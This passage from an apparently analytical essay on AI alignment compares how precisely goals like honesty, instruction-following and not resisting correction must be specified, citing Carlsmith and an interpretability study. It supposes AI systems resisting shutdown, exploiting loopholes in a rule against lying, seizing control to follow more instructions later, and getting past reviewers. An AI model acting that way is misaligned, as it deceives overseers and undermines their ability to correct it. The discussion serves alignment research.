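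The definition therefore has to mention people. Perhaps resistance means staying on when someone with the authority to switch the robot off has asked it to stop, or would ask if they knew what it was doing. This definition depends on authority, which is a norm, and on what people would ask for if they knew more, which is a counterfactual about a mind. An AI that argues against its own shutdown might be resisting or giving useful advice. We would also have to decide whether an AI is resisting if it never disobeys anyone but makes itself so indispensable that nobody will dare to switch it off.

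A baseline of inaction fails for this goal in a different way. Suppose an AI does nothing while its operator looks for the off switch in the wrong room. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, there is no alternative to compare with the AI's choice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that an agent that takes the default action then counts as intending no outcomes. To classify silence as resistance, the programmer has to specify what the AI should have said.

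### Changing models and using the concepts

A definition of intention in terms of beliefs and choices doesn't mention atoms, so it could still apply after a revolution in physics. If an operator asked for tea, she still asked for tea after the AI learns about quantum fields. A definition of diamond is more likely to be affected because it refers to nuclei and bonds, though it caused problems only in rare cases such as carbon-14. New physics could also affect goals about conduct. Carlsmith imagines an AI whose concept of lying depends on something like Newtonian mechanics and stops applying properly when the AI adopts something like quantum mechanics.

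Intent is more exposed than diamond to changes in psychology and society. If psychologists concluded that people have no stable utilities, because their preferences depend on how one asks, the full definition of intent would refer to something that doesn't exist. New technology also creates doubtful cases, and new ways of giving instructions appear much more often than new kinds of carbon. If an operator's software drafts and sends her messages, it may be unclear which of them are her instructions. If an AI runs as a thousand copies, it may be unclear whether switching one off counts as shutting the AI down.

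The comparison changes again for a system that already has a rich world model. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether six fairly small open language models represent what a sender wants. In each message, the sender shared something they had made, such as a birdhouse, and wanted either acknowledgement or criticism. The two versions of each message ended with the same words, and only an earlier sentence showed which response the sender wanted.

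Kwon trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations using seven ways of phrasing the two wishes, then tested it on an eighth. It identified the wish every time in all six models, while a classifier given only the words did no better than chance. When the message only implied the wish, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for the sender's mother, accuracy was still 87 to 95 per cent. Two of the models represented the stated wish even before they were trained to follow instructions.

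The models didn't always act on their knowledge of what a sender wanted. When senders wanted only acknowledgement, three of the models complied 57 to 65 per cent of the time and otherwise offered feedback. Adding a suitable direction to their activations raised this to between 85 and 98 per cent. Finding that direction took some searching because the obvious candidate didn't work, and adding the working direction strongly enough could override an explicit request. The experiment covers one simple choice between two wishes and doesn't test cases like the passports in boxes. Still, it suggests that models learn what people mean without being given a definition, and that connecting this knowledge to behaviour is a separate problem, as it is for diamond.

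If a model has both concepts, a label of about the same length could pick out either one. Each goal then needs further choices, listed in the last column.

| Goal | A case that a short definition gets wrong | Terms it needs | After a change of world model | Further choices, given a good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make as much diamond as possible | Molten carbon may count | Nuclei, bonds, a measure of time | Ordinary diamond still counts; carbon-14 is doubtful | Time, space and risk |
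| Do what the instruction means | The robot throws out the passport | Beliefs, utilities, counterfactuals, a reference set | Probably survives new physics; new ways of giving instructions are doubtful | Whose instructions count, and what goes without saying |
| Do not deceive | The shopkeeper "deceives" the customer about a birthday | The same, plus another agent's beliefs and the truth | Probably survives new physics; messages written by software are doubtful | Bluffs, magic tricks and silence |
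| Do not resist correction | The robot may not charge its battery | Intention, authority, a baseline | Probably survives new physics; copies of the AI are doubtful | Who may correct it, and what counts as resistance |

Goals about intent, norms and obedience look longer than diamond when we specify them starting from physics, because they require describing most of how minds work, and some of their terms depend on norms that no physical theory contains. That difference mostly disappears if we start from a good model instead. If each remaining choice takes about 10 bits, as with diamond, the totals are probably similar, although nobody has measured them.

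A system that follows instructions can also ask about doubtful cases. A commenter on *Simplifying Corrigibility* suggests telling the AI not to manipulate people and asking it to explain what it thinks manipulation means, so that both sides can agree on a definition. The programmer then doesn't have to foresee every doubtful case, such as bluffs and magic tricks. A pure diamond maximizer has no reason to care what people meant by "diamond", unless its programmers add a goal of deferring to them.

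Asking works only if the system already follows instructions fairly well. The reply to the commenter was that a later instruction can't correct a system that gives priority to earlier ones. A system that tries to follow as many instructions as possible might ignore a few now to gain control and follow far more later. The two sides disagreed about how close to the right goal a system has to be before people can correct the remaining errors by talking to it.

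### When small errors matter

A goal that is complicated to define exactly may still be easy to approximate well enough. Carlsmith compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training. The second AI might behave badly in some strange situation, but not necessarily in any it actually meets. People's concepts of honesty also differ a little. If Bob and Sally agree about all everyday cases, and you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual one, Bob's slightly different concept isn't much reason to expect him to lie in it.

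In Carlsmith's example, a system needs only a reasonably good concept of a cat to recognize one in an unfamiliar photograph. It needs a better concept to make the most cat-like image possible, because it will take that concept to an extreme. Carlsmith thinks that honesty and corrigibility mostly require recognition. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing to say. Even if an AI did look for the most "schmonest" action, meaning the one that best fits its slightly wrong concept of honesty, that action probably wouldn't involve seizing power, whereas most long-term outcome goals give an AI some reason to seek power.

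This is an intuition, and Carlsmith says he is open to arguments against it. He points out that nobody has given a detailed argument that a small error in a corrigible AI's criteria would usually lead to catastrophe.

The difference between recognizing and maximizing can be large. Suppose an agent has a million possible plans and misclassifies a thousand of them as acceptable. If it picks a plan for unrelated reasons and then checks it, the plan will be one of these mistakes about one time in a thousand. If it is a maximizer, it compares all million plans, and if one of the mistakes scores highest, it chooses that mistake every time.

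A rule can come under the same pressure when an agent combines it with an ambitious outcome goal. Suppose an AI has to make as much money as possible without lying. Of its million plans, 10,000 involve lies, and these earn more than any honest plan. If its concept of lying covers 99 per cent of them, the other 100 are the most profitable plans it is allowed to use, so it picks one. The laboratory AI got past the reviewers in a similar way, without ever considering whether it was deceiving anyone.

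Carlsmith calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest problems for corrigibility. It can arise even in an AI that only follows instructions, if the instructions are to pursue some long-term result. The other big problem is how much weight the AI should give a rule such as honesty. An AI that gives honesty too little weight will lie when the stakes are high enough, while one that gives it absolute priority may become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it says could count as a lie. A pure diamond maximizer needs no such weight, because it has nothing to balance diamond against.

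Some outcome goals also put little pressure on an agent to exploit flaws in their definitions. An agent that wants one diamond on a table by Friday, and stops once it is fairly sure it has one, has little reason to look for odd materials that fit its definition of diamond. Even the full diamond maximizer is under less of this pressure than most maximizers, because no material can score much more per atom than diamond does.

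The harder an agent searches for ways around a concept, the more exact the concept has to be. A rough concept of honesty may be enough for an AI that books flights. The same concept may fail if the operator asks that AI to make a company as profitable as possible over ten years, even though honesty has become no more complicated.
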